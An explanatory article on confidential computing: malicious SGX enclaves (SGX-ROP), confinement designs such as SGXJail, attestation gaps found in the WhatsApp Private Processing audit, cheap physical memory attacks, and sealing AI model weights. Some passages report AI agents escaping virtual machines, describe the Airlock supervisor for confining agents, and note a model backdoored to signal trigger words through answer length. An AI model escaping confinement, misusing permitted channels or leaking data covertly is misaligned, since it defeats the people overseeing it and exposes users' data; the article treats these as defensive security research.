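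Daniel Gruss told PortSwigger that Intel should change the hardware so that the host and enclave share only the minimum memory required. The host would explicitly share particular areas, and the enclave could not access the rest. He said this "would solve the problem". The change would address the one-way isolation itself, while switching off TSX only removes a tool the attack uses. The next section covers SGXJail and other designs that limit what an enclave can reach.

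### What became of TSX and desktop SGX

Intel had already broken the published attack by accident, about four months before the paper appeared. TSX had a fault that could make memory operations take effect in the wrong order, so in October 2018 Intel updated its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a chip operates. According to a white paper by Intel (2021), the update made every TSX transaction inside an SGX enclave fail. The affected chips included all sixth-generation Core processors, including the i7-6700K.

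The researchers acknowledge in IAIK's *SGX-ROP*, the online repository for the paper's code, that the microcode update "inadvertently" breaks the attack in its published form. Their test machine was presumably running older microcode. For ordinary users in 2019, the danger from this attack depended on whether their computer had received a recent update. The update did not change one-way isolation, so an enclave on an updated machine can still read and write its host's memory.

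Researchers later found that TSX, the feature malicious enclaves had exploited, had a different flaw, TSX Asynchronous Abort, which could leak data. Intel protected enclaves from their hosts by fixing the flaw in microcode. It explained in its advisory that SGX treats system software as untrusted, so it cannot rely on the operating system to turn TSX off. According to the same advisory, a remote user can check through attestation whether the machine has the fix.

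In June 2021 Intel began to disable TSX by default for all software, inside enclaves or not, on most desktop chips that had it. The first update covered sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors and some ninth-generation ones. According to Intel's support pages, a second update added more chips, including some from the tenth generation. Developers can turn TSX back on for testing, but Intel does not support this for normal use because the ordering fault remains.

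In its datasheet for the twelfth-generation Core processors, Intel (2025) lists both SGX and TSX among technologies that it has deprecated and no longer supports. New personal computers therefore lack the combination that the Graz team used in 2019, and on older ones the updates disable one of the two features.

Intel has not given SGX-ROP as a reason for moving its plans for personal computers away from SGX. Anil Rao, an Intel vice president, wrote in *Rising to the Challenge* that the company had turned instead to security features designed with its partners in the PC industry. His explanation does not mention malicious enclaves, and he describes SGX on Xeon server processors as going "full steam ahead". The timing is not evidence that the paper influenced the decision.

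TSX has also survived on servers. In January 2026 the Linux maintainers accepted a change by Borisov (2026), in *x86/tsx*, that turns TSX on by default on processors without the Asynchronous Abort flaw. Borisov argued that nobody had reported a new TSX vulnerability since 2019 and that some customers of SUSE, a Linux company, relied on the feature. The processors he names include Ice Lake, Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids Xeons, which belong to the server line where Intel kept SGX. The 2019 experiment used a desktop chip, so it does not establish whether SGX-ROP would work on any of these processors.

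## Confining an enclave, and whether SGX-ROP carries over to AI hardware

Confinement limits what an enclave can read, write or call outside itself, while confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading what is inside. A web page in a browser tab cannot read the user's files, but the computer's owner can inspect the page, so the tab has confinement without confidentiality. An SGX enclave has confidentiality but very little confinement, and SGX-ROP exploited this combination.

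*SGXJail*, by Weiser, Mayr and colleagues, proposes a way to confine SGX enclaves. The team included all three researchers behind SGX-ROP. The paper points out that an enclave can turn hostile even if its author is honest, because an outsider may exploit a bug to take it over.

### How SGXJail works

An enclave can read its host program's memory, write to it, and choose where in the program's code execution continues when the enclave exits. According to Weiser and colleagues, the operating system could block the choice of exit point by making almost all of the program's code non-executable before each call to the enclave and checking the exit point afterwards, but changing the page tables so often would be slow. SGXJail leaves the enclave with all three abilities but runs it inside a different program, so they apply to that program instead.

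SGXJail loads the enclave into a separate sandbox process. Operating systems keep the memory of different processes apart, so the enclave can read and write only the sandbox process's memory, which holds nothing of value. The two processes share a small area of memory, 12 kilobytes in each direction in the prototype. To call the enclave, the host program copies its input into this area, and a short piece of code in the sandbox process passes it to the enclave. The enclave's results and requests travel back the same way.

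The enclave could still take over the sandbox process and make system calls from it. SGXJail therefore uses seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts a process's system calls, to block every call except `futex`, which lets the sandbox and host processes wait for and wake each other, and `exit_group`, which shuts the sandbox process down. An enclave that repeated SGX-ROP here could use only those two calls, unless the kernel's handling of them had a bug. The enclave can still send the host program a request to open a file, but the host does so only if its developer chose to offer that service.

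Existing enclaves run under SGXJail unmodified, with their original signatures, but developers have to recompile the host program. SGXJail deliberately blocks enclaves from accessing the host's memory directly, which breaks those that rely on this access, including some of Intel's own that use it for speed. The prototype did not support multithreaded enclaves.

### What it costs

Weiser and colleagues measured the slowdown from confinement on a laptop with a 2.3-gigahertz Intel i5-6200U processor. A call into the enclave took 22,094 processor cycles instead of 15,624, and a call out of it took 19,515 instead of 13,438. Each call therefore took almost three microseconds longer, so the total slowdown depends on how often the enclave and the host communicate.

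| Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Computation inside the enclave, with no calls | None |
| 10,000 outward calls per second of enclave work | Below 3% |
| 50,000 outward calls per second of enclave work | About 11% |
| 113,000 outward calls per second of enclave work | About 20% |
| Writing encrypted files with Intel's protected file library | About 20% at most |

At 113,000 calls, the outward calls take as long as the enclave's own work, and the researchers say a developer should redesign such an enclave anyway. They used an artificial workload for these rates because they knew of no standard benchmark for enclaves. Its outward calls did almost nothing, so a real program that calls out equally often should slow down proportionally less. The file test was also meant as a worst case, since the enclave only opened, wrote and closed files.

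These slowdowns are small enough that speed is a weak reason to leave a third-party enclave unconfined. But the host's developer or the computer's administrator has to decide to confine it.

### The hardware version

Weiser and colleagues also designed a hardware version, HSGXJail, which needs no second process. It uses memory protection keys, an Intel feature that lets a program label each page of its memory with one of 16 keys and switch access to each key on or off. The host would assign one key to its own pages and a second key to the enclave and a few pages for exchanging data. It would then switch off access to its own pages just before entering the enclave.

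On existing chips, an enclave could restore the access itself. The proposal would make the processor block the instruction that does this inside a confined enclave. A new entry instruction would also store the return point where the enclave cannot change it, so the enclave could exit only to that point. One program could confine up to 15 enclaves this way without reusing keys.

The researchers expected the feature to cause almost no slowdown, but they could only estimate this because no chip had it. They wanted Intel to release the feature immediately as a microcode update. Intel does not appear to have done so, and it later dropped SGX from new desktop processors, where users were most likely to load a stranger's enclave.

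### Microsoft's "strict memory" option

Windows VBS enclaves can also read and write their host's memory, although the SGX-ROP experiment did not cover them. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Watson, 2025), a Microsoft post for enclave developers, discusses this access as a danger to the enclave. A program that calls an enclave often supplies an address where the enclave should write its answer. If a hostile program supplies an address inside the enclave, an enclave that doesn't check the address overwrites its own data. In Watson's example, the host uses this to gain control of a buffer that holds a secret. Watson advises developers to check that every address the enclave receives lies outside it, and to copy data into the enclave before checking it, because the host could otherwise change the data after the check and before the enclave uses it.

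In March 2025 Microsoft added a "strict memory" option to its Windows development kit. It prevents an enclave from accessing its host's memory directly and makes it use two copying functions instead. The option protects an honest enclave from a hostile host, but it does not confine a malicious enclave, because the enclave's developer can leave it off. Even with the option on, the copying functions move data in both directions, and Watson mentions no limit on which host addresses they can reach. A host that distrusts an enclave would still need to isolate it, for example in a separate process.

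### What host memory can an enclave reach?

SGX-ROP depended on the enclave's access to its host's memory, so a good first question about hardware that runs AI models is whether an enclave on it has the same access.

| Design | Host memory the enclave can reach | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | All the memory of the program that loaded it | The operating system, which separates programs |
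| Windows VBS enclave | All the memory of the process that loaded it, but only through copying functions if its developer chose strict memory | The operating system, which separates processes |
| Intel TDX | Pages shared for communication | Memory tables that map the virtual machine's addresses |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Pages shared for communication | Memory tables that the hypervisor controls |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | None directly, since messages pass through a fixed channel | Amazon's Nitro System |
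| NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode | Shared buffers, but not the private memory of the virtual machine using the GPU | The main processor's protections and the GPU's own access rules |

Confidential virtual machines are better confined than enclaves because they use ordinary virtualization. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the processor translates every address twice. The virtual machine's operating system controls the first translation, and the hypervisor controls the second, which determines the data's location in physical memory. A virtual machine therefore cannot reach a page that the hypervisor has not mapped for it. Intel's processors have an equivalent second translation.

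This mechanism predates confidential computing. AMD added a table that records which virtual machine owns each page to stop a hostile hypervisor from swapping or corrupting pages. The *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) likewise describes Intel's threat model as mainly concerned with protecting virtual machines from a hostile host. Ordinary virtualization already protected the host from its guests, and neither company designed these features for that purpose.

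SGX-ROP as published therefore does not carry over to a confidential virtual machine, which has no surrounding program whose memory it could rewrite. A hostile virtual machine would have to find a bug in the hypervisor or in the software that handles its requests, whereas SGX-ROP needed no bug. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have escaped from virtual machines by exploiting bugs and misconfigurations.

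Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Amazon's Nitro Enclaves among the products for confidential inference. In their general design for such a service, the enclave communicates with the outside only through a predefined tunnel to its host. Programs at the host's end of the tunnel fetch the encrypted model, contact the key server and carry users' prompts and answers. The host's operator can therefore cut off any of this traffic, even if it is encrypted.

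### Confidential GPUs

A confidential GPU has, in a sense, two hosts. One is the physical machine it is installed in, whose operator may be hostile. The other is a confidential virtual machine that runs on that machine's main processor and sends the GPU its work. A malicious GPU would threaten the virtual machine most, because the virtual machine holds the decrypted prompts and possibly the model.

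Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined this arrangement on NVIDIA's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). NVIDIA has published few technical details, so they instrumented its open-source drivers and intercepted calls from the closed ones. They found that the GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory. The two exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of unprotected memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts or verifies it.

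The GPU also restricts its own compute engines, the parts that run a model's calculations. Once an engine has used the GPU's protected memory, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. This rule keeps secrets from leaking out of the GPU and stops a malicious program running there from searching the virtual machine for data. The GPU's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of the design from the drivers' behaviour and NVIDIA's patents.

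The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) separately protects the machine's operator. *CAPIO* (2025) describes how the IOMMU limits a device to particular regions of system memory, much as a hypervisor's tables limit a virtual machine.

### What direct device access changes

Staging buffers are slow because every transfer adds a fixed overhead on the main processor, which must prepare the buffer and encrypt the data, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX. Work that stays within the GPU runs at almost full speed. Chipmakers therefore want to let devices read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly.

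The TDISP industry standard makes this possible. The device first proves its identity and firmware version to the virtual machine, and the two encrypt the link between them. Once the virtual machine accepts the device, the device no longer needs a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues note that in Intel's version the device becomes part of what the virtual machine has to trust.

Direct access thus partly recreates the SGX arrangement, because a protected component can again access the memory of the software that uses it. The IOMMU still limits the device to memory assigned to it, whereas SGX never limited enclaves this way within their host program. The danger to the virtual machine depends on how much memory it exposes to the device and whether the GPU's compute engines remain confined. Checking the device's firmware helps, but genuine firmware can still have bugs. *CVM-Store* (2026) warns that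 direct device access exposes a confidential virtual machine to malicious behaviour by the device.

Most systems do not work this way yet. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still supported only staging buffers in early 2026, and Linux gained its first support for device authentication and link encryption that February. Current AMD processors support direct access, but *CVM-Store*, published in October 2026, says TDISP hardware is not yet widely available.

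NVIDIA also offers "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which an AI company runs its models on dedicated machines it controls at someone else's site. The site's owner then presumably has no hypervisor beneath the model to confine it, and would have to rely on controls outside the machines, such as a firewall.

### Sandboxes inside enclaves

When a customer sends private data to a service in an enclave, the service's own code may leak it. Several systems confine untrusted code within the enclave to prevent this.

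Ryoan (2016), one of the earliest sandboxes for enclave code, runs untrusted code in SGX under software fault isolation, which adds checks to keep code within its assigned memory. Weiser and colleagues consider it unsuitable for ordinary third-party enclaves because developers have to recompile the enclave, which can then handle only one call and keep no data from it. *CHANCEL* (Ahmad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a sandbox that separates several customers within one SGX enclave, even if the program serving them is malicious. Giving each customer a separate enclave would be considerably slower. Other projects run programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format also used in web browsers. TWINE, for example, puts a WebAssembly runtime inside SGX to mediate between the program and the operating system, according to the survey *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing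 Layer* (2025).

Confidential virtual machines need such sandboxes too, since they contain an operating system and many programs. In *Erebor*, Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues assume that any of this software may deliberately disclose a customer's data. Their system puts a small monitor inside the virtual machine's kernel and processes each customer's data in a sandbox. The monitor keeps other software out of the sandbox and restricts how the sandbox can send data out, including by covert means. The cloud company doesn't have to change the host. *Erebor* increased the running time of realistic tasks, including running a large language model, by 4.5% to 13.2%.

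*Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) describes Cabin, a system that uses AMD's privilege levels within a protected virtual machine. Cabin runs a program at a lower level and filters its system calls. Each call takes several times as long, but two sets of test programs slowed down by only about 5% and 10%.

These sandboxes would also limit a malicious component that shares a virtual machine with honest software. A hypervisor cannot do this, because it controls only the virtual machine's boundary, not the programs inside it.

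### Confining an agent with a second virtual machine

A monitor inside the same virtual machine as the code it watches is at risk if that code takes over the operating system. *Sharing is caring* (2026) presents MICA, a system that connects separate, mutually distrusting protected virtual machines. Each one supplies a policy stating which others it may communicate with and how. Firmware checks the policies against one another and enforces them. The attestation includes the policies, so a customer can confirm before sending any data that a component has no unapproved channel to the outside.

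Abdollahi and colleagues built on MICA to confine AI agents, models that use tools and act on a user's behalf. They put the agent and its supervisor in separate protected virtual machines. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so every connection and file request goes through the supervisor, which checks it against the user's policy and logs it. The agent receives only fake passwords and access keys, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in approved requests. Even if the agent takes over its machine's operating system, it cannot change the policy or the log.

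Tests of the system covered twelve tasks, each repeated six times. The average time per task rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, and to 95.0 when the supervisor also sent its log to a tamper-proof outside ledger. Most of that time was spent waiting for the AI model, so a 33% increase in local processing time raised the total by a much smaller percentage.

MICA and Airlock both use Arm's version of confidential virtual machines. No commercial processor supported it when Abdollahi and colleagues did their work, so they approximated the hardware on a small development board, and their timings are rough. They argue from Airlock's design that it is secure. Their experiments measured its speed but did not test it against a hostile agent.

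### Misusing the permitted interface

A confined enclave can still misuse whatever its host permits. If the host's developer lets an enclave request any file, SGXJail will pass the request on. Marschalek's ransomware enclave had a host program that forwarded its system calls, so SGXJail would not have stopped it.

Even with a narrower interface, an enclave can attack its host in less obvious ways. It can return malformed data that triggers a bug in the host, or trick the host into using its own permissions for the enclave's benefit (a confused deputy attack). Weiser and colleagues recommend that developers treat the interface the way web developers treat untrusted requests, validating every value and checking that calls arrive in a sensible order. No general tool can do this, because what counts as valid depends on the application.

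Validation is also limited when the host cannot read the data or when many outputs are legitimate. A password manager's enclave may need to send encrypted backups to a server, and the host cannot tell whether a backup also contains something it should not. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees. An agent allowed to send email can send a harmful one to an approved address, just as a sealed model allowed to answer questions can give a harmful answer.

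## What attestation proves about the code inside

A host that cannot read an enclave can still request its attestation, as can a remote user. A valid attestation shows that a certified key signed a particular measurement. It does not show that the code inside behaves well, though people often draw that conclusion.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is benign. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide from the US research institute RAND, blurs this distinction. It defines attestation as technical assurance about properties such as an AI model's "performance, fairness, robustness, and transparency". Companies do use the word that way in compliance paperwork, but the same page lists Intel's and AMD's enclaves as products to consider, and their signatures contain nothing about fairness.

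### From a valid signature to good behaviour

Anyone who infers good behaviour from a valid attestation relies on five premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The signing key is genuine and nobody has copied it | The manufacturer's certificate shows that it is genuine; its secrecy depends on how well the chip resists attack |
| The measurement covers everything that affects the program's behaviour | An examination of what the system loads as it starts |
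| The published source code produces the measured program | An independent rebuild, or a trustworthy record of the original build |
| The source code does what its reviewers think | Reading and testing |
| Nothing relevant changes after launch | The program's design, and any monitoring while it runs |

The attestation supplies only the certificate and the measurement. Someone has to establish the other items in the table separately, and a mistake in any item does not invalidate the signature.

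### A setting outside the measurement

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. An AI model that summarises unread messages has to read them, so Meta runs such models in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Meta (2025) promised that with this service, called Private Processing, no one outside the conversation, "not even Meta or WhatsApp", could read the messages.

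Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for ways around the promise. One of the flaws described by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, shows how an incomplete measurement misleads a user:

1. The host launches the approved virtual machine, and the processor measures it.
2. The virtual machine opens a virtual disk supplied by the host and copies settings and certificates from it. The measurement does not cover this disk.
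3. One of the settings can make a background service load extra code when it starts. An insider at Meta who controls the disk can therefore supply both the setting and the code.
4. The insider's code runs with full privileges inside the virtual machine, where it can replace the main program with one that copies out users' messages.
5. A user's phone asks for an attestation, finds exactly the measurement it expects and sends the messages.

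The hardware worked correctly throughout. The approved program started on a genuine chip and then followed an instruction from the party it was supposed to keep out.

Meta fixed the flaw by allowing only harmless characters in these settings and rejecting names known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that an enclave must either measure what it loads or treat it as hostile. Measuring everything would be simpler, but some of these files presumably differ from machine to machine, so no single published measurement would match them all.

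### What else the WhatsApp audit found

Six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on the system in February 2025, with access to its source code and to machines in Meta's network. They reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. Several were further cases in which the phone did not check something that affected its user's privacy.

The transparency log is a public list of approved measurements that Cloudflare maintains for Meta. A phone accepts only measurements in the log, so outside researchers can at least learn which programs Meta has approved.

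| Gap | What an insider could have done | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement left out hardware description tables that the host supplies | Run code that reads and writes the virtual machine's memory as it starts | Fixed |
| The virtual machine switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never verified the GPU's attestation | Substitute a device that imitates a protected GPU and records the data | Fixed |
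| The phone believed the firmware version in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as current | Fixed |
| The phone accepted measurements from test logs that nobody monitored | Run a malicious program that researchers would never see in the main log | Fixed |
| Log entries never expired | Return to an approved program with a known flaw | Fixed |
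| The hash of some private files covered their contents but not their names | Rename files so that the program used them differently | Not fixed |

On the file names, Meta replied that it had designed the system so that these files could not run unmeasured code. The problem with the hardware tables extends beyond Meta. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite separate research that used the same omission to insert code into confidential virtual machines.

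By launch, Meta had fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. In the audit, Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see user data during normal processing or keep it afterwards, and they confirmed that the phone refuses to connect to an enclave that shows evidence of tampering. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware.

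Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves can support private AI features, and that the flaws lay in how Meta had used them. That is fair, but only somewhat reassuring for users of other services. Meta made these mistakes despite its wealth and a strong reason to get the design right, and an ordinary user's phone would have accepted every resulting attestation.

### Matching the program to its source

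A published measurement is meaningful only if somebody knows which code produced it. Reviewers prefer to read source code, the text that programmers write, but the processor measures the binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler makes from it. Anyone who controls the build can add code to the binary that isn't in the source. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the company's build server to insert malicious code into software updates. The source code stayed clean, and investigators found the change only by examining the build machines.

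At WhatsApp, Hess and colleagues found that a developer compiled the bootloader by hand and that the build system then fetched it from internal storage. They imagined an engineer replacing it with a version that checked only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. This version would pass every normal test, and Meta would publish its measurement along with a legitimate update. The auditors thought anyone, even Meta's other security engineers, would be highly unlikely to ever discover the change.

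The usual remedy is a reproducible build, which gives an identical binary every time anyone compiles the same source. Independent people can then rebuild the program and compare the results. *Attestable Builds*, a paper from Cambridge and Linz, explains why such builds are hard to achieve. Compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps, list files in varying order and record folder names. Digital signatures made during a build often contain random numbers. Every component the program depends on has to be reproducible too.

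Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. A reproducible build protects people only if someone repeats it, which outsiders cannot do if the source is secret.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the software inside a TEE instead. An open-source virtual machine starts in the TEE, downloads the source code and records its hash. It compiles the code in a sandbox, and the hardware then signs a certificate that links the virtual machine, the source hash and the finished binary. The developer publishes the certificate in a transparency log, and a customer can check it almost instantly without compiling anything.

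The team's prototype, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, added 42 seconds to the start of a build and made the build itself take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. It compiled large projects such as the Linux kernel, and Debian packages that had failed to build reproducibly. The added time is small compared with years of work on a project's build tools.

The method also suits companies that keep their source code private. Auditors usually name the version of the source they examined, not the binary that customers receive. An attestable build would let an AI company show that its enclave runs the version an auditor approved, without publishing the source.

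A sceptic can check a reproducible build on any computer, but an attestable build uses one attestation to support another. Customers therefore have to trust the hardware vendor twice, and anyone able to forge attestations could also forge the build certificate. Hugenroth and colleagues modelled their protocol formally and verified it with a software tool, assuming that the hardware works.

Meta has since automated its builds and now checks where each component came from. Hess and colleagues consider the issue only partly resolved because outsiders still cannot reproduce the full image.

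### When the right program does the wrong thing

Even if the binary matches the source exactly, a user who did not write the code still has to work out whether its guaranteed behaviour is to protect their data or to keep all of it, as Gloria Z points out. Gloria Z gives the example of a personal AI agent that its owner runs in an Amazon enclave. The owner checks the attestation and finds the right program. But the agent is designed to do its thinking by sending prompts to Anthropic's Claude over the internet, so Anthropic receives the owner's data even though everything is working as intended.

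Ordinary bugs in attested code matter as much as hidden purposes. The WhatsApp virtual machines contained outdated encryption libraries with publicly known flaws. An attestation would have correctly identified those versions, but would not itself have shown that they were flawed.

Reviewing an AI system's source code does not examine the model itself. Hess and colleagues describe a model that insiders trained to give much longer answers whenever a message contains certain words. The answers are encrypted, but anyone watching the network can see their length and tell from it which requests contained the words. A reviewer would find no trace of this in the program that runs the model. Meta agreed that the problem exists, judged its impact low and has not fixed it.

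A good review reduces these risks, and attestation makes the review more useful because it lets others check that the program running is the one reviewed. Without attestation, a company could show reviewers one program and run another.

### After launch

A measurement describes how an enclave started. Hugenroth and colleagues note that with AMD SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro, the guarantee covers only the state at boot, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker takes over the program later. They therefore compile in a sandbox, because source code can contain build instructions that attack the virtual machine compiling it.

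Software inside a virtual machine can keep measuring programs as it loads them, but those measurements are only as reliable as that software. Meta had drafted a plan to load applications into running virtual machines and attest to each one separately. Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious application could break out of its container and report a false measurement for itself.

An attacker can also keep using a stolen attestation after the break-in ends. In the version the auditors first saw, the phone did not send a nonce to prevent replays. An attacker who broke into a WhatsApp virtual machine just once could have copied its attestation and the matching encryption key, then impersonated it indefinitely from a machine with no TEE. Meta now ties every attestation to a single connection. This proves that the chip signed the attestation recently, but not that the program is still in the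 state in which it started.

### Physical attacks on memory and keys

So far we have assumed that the signing key is secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that undermine this assumption when an attacker has physical access to the server. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket.

The equipment is cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven, whose researchers led the Battering RAM work, puts its own at under 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they built their setup for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

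| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Up to $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Products attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Result | Infers protected data from encrypted memory traffic | Reads and alters protected memory | Extracts secret keys, including an Intel attestation key |

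All three exploit a weakness in how servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produ ​ces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values, and an attacker who can replace ciphertext can restore an old value without detection. SGX on personal computers avoided this weakness by varying the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, which large workloads need.

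TEE.fail has the most serious consequence for attestation. It extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its own attestations, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date. With this key, the team could sign a report for any measurement without running an enclave. They also passed off a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. Their chat interface for a language model passed every check while running with no protection, and it would have looked the same to users as a properly protected one.

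On AMD's newest server processors, the team recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine but did not extract AMD's attestation key.

The RAND page mentioned above repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". These attacks make that claim unreliable for the servers in question.

### How Intel and AMD replied

Neither Intel nor AMD disputes the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected platforms as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel responded similarly to SGX-ROP, but here the victim is the enclave that SGX and TDX are meant to protect. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical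 Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the KU Leuven team.

Vendors sometimes patch attacks they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates against a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while maintaining that this attack too fell outside the threat model. The memory attacks, however, may be impossible to fix with an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage, also states that a real fix requires new hardware.

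### A software attack in 2026

Keeping attackers physically away from the machine, as AMD and Intel say customers should, does not stop attacks that need no physical access. Shen and Qin demonstrated such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attacker has administrative control of the host and its firmware, which is the kind of attacker SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

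AMD designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Each chip contains a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to derive a key for each firmware version, with more hashes for older versions. Because hashing cannot be reversed, old firmware cannot derive a newer version's key, and a customer who insists on a recent version should be safe. But Shen and Qin recovered the root seed. Anyone who has it can derive the key for every version and forge an attestation for the latest firmware.

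AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD cannot change the flawed code on chips it has sold, and it had relied on the version-linked keys to protect SEV-SNP customers from the flaw. The new attack defeats those keys. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, so customers can avoid it by refusing attestations from that generation.

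Hess and colleagues found that keys stolen from AMD processors were freely available online even earlier, and that AMD still issued certificates for those chips. The WhatsApp phone app originally accepted any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was, so an insider could have used one of these keys to intercept messages. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which the auditors consider a partial fix.

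### Trusting whoever guards the building

If a cheap device can extract a machine's keys, whether to trust its attestation depends partly on where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes of access to the machine. It argues that only locks and guards protect the keys in a large data centre, and that this is reasonable protection against most attackers.

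Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects used to let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere, but are now adding checks that a machine is in a known data centre or restricting access to a list of approved chips. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines in addition to the chipmaker's attestation.

These measures depend on trusting an organisation, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company loses little, since it mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees. WhatsApp users are in a harder position, because the system is meant to exclude the company that guards the machines. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend locked enclosures, numbered seals, switches that cut the power when someone opens a case, and outside inspectors to confirm that these are in place.

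### Vendor keys between states

Most companies that rent servers can accept relying on a chipmaker's keys because the chipmaker would lose far more from being caught forging a single attestation than it could gain from a customer's data, and because the customer can sue the cloud provider.

These pressures would matter little under an AI treaty, and the physical attacks support Gloria Z's worry about states with access to the chips. The data centre's guards would work for the suspect, and neither $1,000 nor 15 minutes would be an obstacle. Technicians could practise on identical machines and extract the keys before an inspector asked for an attestation.

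Influence over the chipmaker would mainly worry America's treaty partners, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

Gloria Z hopes that treaty inspectors can build on commercial services such as WhatsApp's, since an inspector's check is much like the one a user's phone already makes. This is plausible for software, because logs, audits and reproducible builds would help both inspectors and users. But an inspector who can recompile a program and compare the result has no comparable way to confirm that a finished processor matches its design. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem.

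Hugenroth and colleagues offer a partial remedy for software builds. If enclaves from several vendors each run the same reproducible build and produce the same binary, a customer can rely on that binary as long as at least one vendor is honest, without knowing which. Two rival states could use the same idea only if they had suitable chips from vendors under different governments, and only for computations that give identical results on all the chips.

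## Model weights sealed inside an enclave

A state that can extract a chip's keys can defeat attestation, but most people who might steal an AI model cannot. Without an enclave, anyone with an administrator's password can copy the weights from the server's memory. Developers therefore see enclaves as an improvement, despite their flaws.

### Why developers want to seal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief would target a model's weights because they contain the result of everything the developer spent on training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without restrictions or monitoring.

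Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets because they can take up terabytes, whereas an engineer can remember a model's design. A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research know-how, which an enclave can't prevent.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, gave another reason to protect model weights in the abstract of a June 2026 talk. He expects AI models to find security bugs before software ships, which would give defenders a permanent advantage, but he believes attackers would gain the advantage overnight if such a model's weights leaked (Clinton, 2026).

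RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for weights, from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Confidential computing becomes a requirement at SL4, on three conditions:

- The TEE resists physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only code that auditors have examined and signed, and this code uses the weights only to produce answers.

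The experts disagreed about many things, including how many people should have access to the weights, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing not yet ready for production and thought SL5 was not yet possible. The attacks on server memory described in the last section show that many servers still fail the first condition.

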